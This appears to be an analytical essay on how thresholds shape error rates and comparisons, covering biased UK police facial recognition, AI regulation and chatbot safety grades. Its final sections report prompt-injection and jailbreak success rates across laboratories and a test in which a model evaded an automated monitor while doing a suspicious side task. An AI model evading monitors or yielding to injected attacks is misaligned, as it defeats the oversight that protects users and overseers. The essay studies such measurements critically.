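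Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the algorithm was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that gave a potential match from 56% to 14%. At the Home Office's figure of about 25,000 searches a month, this is a drop from roughly 14,000 searches with a lead to 3,500.

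That drop doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because the counts include wrong matches. In the laboratory's test, moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest lowers the share of true matches found by only about eight percentage points. The fall in practice was much larger, perhaps because most of the lost leads were wrong, or because true matches score lower on blurred security-camera images than on the volunteers' clear photographs. The police could find out by rerunning old searches with known outcomes at both thresholds and counting the correct leads that the stricter one removes. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the council's documents, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned by mistake.

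The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police were using, but the published figures strongly suggest it was about 0.80 or lower. Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that over 99% of true matches are found at the police's operating setting, and in the laboratory's test the algorithm reaches 99% only in that range. At 0.80, one in ten searches for a Black woman who is not in the database returns somebody else.

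Even a published threshold wouldn't determine the false positive rate, which also depends on the size of the database. The police database is about 106 times as large as the one in the test. If every comparison had the same independent chance of a false match, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 19%, and the 2.7% rate at 0.80 would become about 94%. The real rates are probably lower, since false matches tend to involve the same faces, but they could still be far above those in the test. A certificate should state the number of photographs in the database as well as the threshold.

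The mix of people the police search for also affects each group's share of the errors. With equal numbers from each group and a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false candidates and White men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, these shares became 9% and 29%. These are shares of all the errors, so the reweighting doesn't change the risk in any single search for a Black woman.

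### The replacement algorithm and the limits of a perfect score

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested it on the same images. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, the new algorithm found every true match and returned no false ones.

At least on these images, the new algorithm dominates the old one in the sense defined in the opening section, because its curve reaches the corner where every true match is found and no false ones are made, and no curve can lie above that. The results also show why a test without a threshold is a poor guide. The old algorithm ranked the right person first 99.9% of the time and the new one 100%. But at the tested threshold where the old algorithm made no false matches, it found only 91.9% of the true ones, while the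 new one still found all of them.

A perfect score can't separate Idemia's algorithm from any other that also made no errors, and it provides little evidence about rare errors because the searches came from only 401 people. If each person counts as one trial, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.7% on the false positive rate, before any adjustment for the larger database.

Outside the perfect range, differences between groups return. At a threshold of 7,727, the algorithm finds 95.3% of true matches for Black men and 90.2% for Black women. The old algorithm at 0.90 found fewer for Black men (83.0%) than for Black women (90.1%), although that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. The group for which a strict threshold misses the most matches therefore depends on the algorithm, so police can't rely on what they learned about the old one.

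The laboratory treats a system as equitable if differences between groups are absent, too small to matter in use, or not statistically significant. The last criterion makes a system more likely to be judged equitable when the test is small. For the old algorithm at 0.85, the laboratory considers the differences in false positives too small to assess as significant, although the false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for White women.

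A finding of no significant bias can mean little when there are few errors, as in an earlier test of another system, NEC's NeoFace. Computer Weekly reported that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police learned in 2023 that they could achieve "equitable" outcomes with a threshold of 0.6. According to Biometric Update, thresholds from 0.60 to 0.62 produced eight false positives, with no significant bias. If two groups are equally large, even a seven-to-one split of eight errors gives a p-value of 0.07, which isn't significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could have detected bias between two such groups only if all eight errors fell in one of them.

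Cognitec responded to criticism of its algorithm by saying that later versions are more accurate and much less biased, according to Biometric Update. The police were using version 5.5 when the current version was 5.9. Cognitec may be right, but its response also implies that a result for one version cannot be used to certify another.

Anyone can use the laboratory's tables to detect reversals between groups, and a buyer could use the two reports to compare the two algorithms. Outsiders cannot apply those tables to actual police searches because the operating threshold is secret. Even the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late 2025, as it complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

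Human checks are supposed to catch the remaining errors, and a loose threshold leaves them more to catch. Police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead and needs further evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which retells a Guardian report. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) sets out the government's plans for a law and an independent body with powers to enforce standards. Such a body could require police forces to disclose the threshold, the database size and both error rates for each group.

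### AI laws that leave the number to the developer

AI laws mostly require developers to choose a limit and explain it. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy but doesn't specify a figure. Article 9 comes closer to the idea of an operating point, because it requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand and suited to the system's purpose.

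Choosing the threshold beforehand stops a provider from picking the one that makes its system look best after seeing the results. But two providers can still choose different thresholds, as in the Apple filter example in the opening section. A regulator is better placed than a buyer to deal with this, because the provider's technical documentation must include test logs and reports. If the logs contain the score for every case, the regulator can work out the error rates at any threshold. But it can compare two systems directly only if both providers tested on the same cases.

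Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models must judge whether the risk from a model is acceptable. They define their own risk tiers in measurable terms, mainly by what a model can do. They must justify how they use the tiers to make that judgment and leave a safety margin. The code doesn't set a maximum rate of harmful answers or specify how many attempts a test should allow, so two developers can both follow it while one tests with a single attempt and the other with a thousand.

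California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, but it describes the probability only as a "foreseeable and material risk". New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on frameworks written by developers and let developers choose the error rates. Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a developer kept to its own threshold, but ranking two developers would also require a shared test.

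There is a reasonable case for this flexibility. A legislature that wrote a 1% false-alarm limit into law in 2025 might have forced developers to use the wrong filter, as the costs in the previous section illustrate. That limit would also be hard to change. NIST's login rules suggest a middle course, in which an agency sets a number and revises it as the technology improves, without new legislation.

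### Grades for chatbots

MLCommons, an industry consortium, gives chatbots one of five safety grades in its AILuminate benchmark. It sets the cut-offs between grades by the share of answers that violate its rules. In version 1.0, most cut-offs are multiples of the violation rate of a reference system built from open models. A chatbot is "Poor" above three times that rate, "Fair" above one and a half times, "Good" from one and a half times down to half, and "Very Good" below half. "Excellent" requires a violation rate below 0.1%, regardless of the reference system.

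If the reference system violates the rules in 2% of its answers, a chatbot at 0.9% and one at 0.2% are both "Very Good", although the first fails more than four times as often. The chatbot at 0.9% is much closer to one at 1.1%, which is only "Good". A better reference system would lower most of the grades even if the chatbots stayed the same. But changing the cut-offs can never put the worse of two chatbots in a higher grade, because every cut-off applies to the same number.

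That stability doesn't extend to repeated attempts. Two chatbots with the same average violation rate get the same grade, even if one fails consistently on a few prompts and the other fails occasionally on every prompt. MLCommons could show buyers this difference by publishing, next to each grade, the share of prompts that produced at least one violation in 1, 10 and 100 answers.

### What laboratories publish about repeated attempts

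No industry standard exists for measuring prompt injection, so each laboratory chooses its own test. VentureBeat compared what four of them had published by spring 2026. The table describes their practice at that time, and all four have since released newer models or are likely to.

| Laboratory and product | Where it tested prompt injection | Attempt budgets reported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use and browser | 1, 10 and 100 for tool use; 1 and 200 for coding and computer use |
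| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors to other services | None, a single score |
| Google, Gemini 3 | No published test | None |
| Meta, defenses for Llama | A public benchmark of 97 agent tasks | None |

Only Anthropic's figures would let a reader detect whether a ranking reverses when the number of allowed attempts changes, and mostly for Anthropic's own models. Its later card for Claude Opus 5 also covers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as described in the section on rare harmful outputs, but a buyer comparing the two then depends on Anthropic's tests of a competitor's model.

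OpenAI's single score was 0.963 for GPT-5.5, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose about eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI's score covers attacks it already knew about, while Anthropic's browser test used an attacker that adapted to the model, so ranking the two companies by these figures would mean very little. Meta's figures measure how well added defenses work, and Google reported better resistance but gave no number.

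In an earlier comparison of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, VentureBeat also found that only Anthropic reported how attack success grows with repeated attempts. Outside testers can partly fill this gap. The company Promptfoo found that its success rate in getting around GPT-5.2's safety training rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when it used multi-turn conversations. This shows that persistence matters, but not which model would rank first, because the test covered only one model.

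Anthropic dropped its measure of direct prompt injection, where the user types the attack, from the Opus 4.6 system card because it considers attacks hidden in other material more relevant to businesses. VentureBeat accepts the reason but points out that the change makes models from different years harder to compare.

Safeguards can also change which use of a model looks more dangerous. Without them, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded far more often in the browser than in coding, but with them the rate was 0.5% in the browser and 2.09% in coding. The 0.5% figure applies to Anthropic's own products. Companies that connect through the developer interface don't get those safeguards, so they should compare models by the figures without safeguards or test their own complete systems.

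The problem of the false-alarm limit also arises in monitoring. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without alerting an automated monitor, and the model succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason at length. Anthropic chose the monitor's detection threshold internally, and a different model might be the hardest to catch at another threshold. Others could check this only if a laboratory published how often each model evades the monitor at two or more false-alarm rates.
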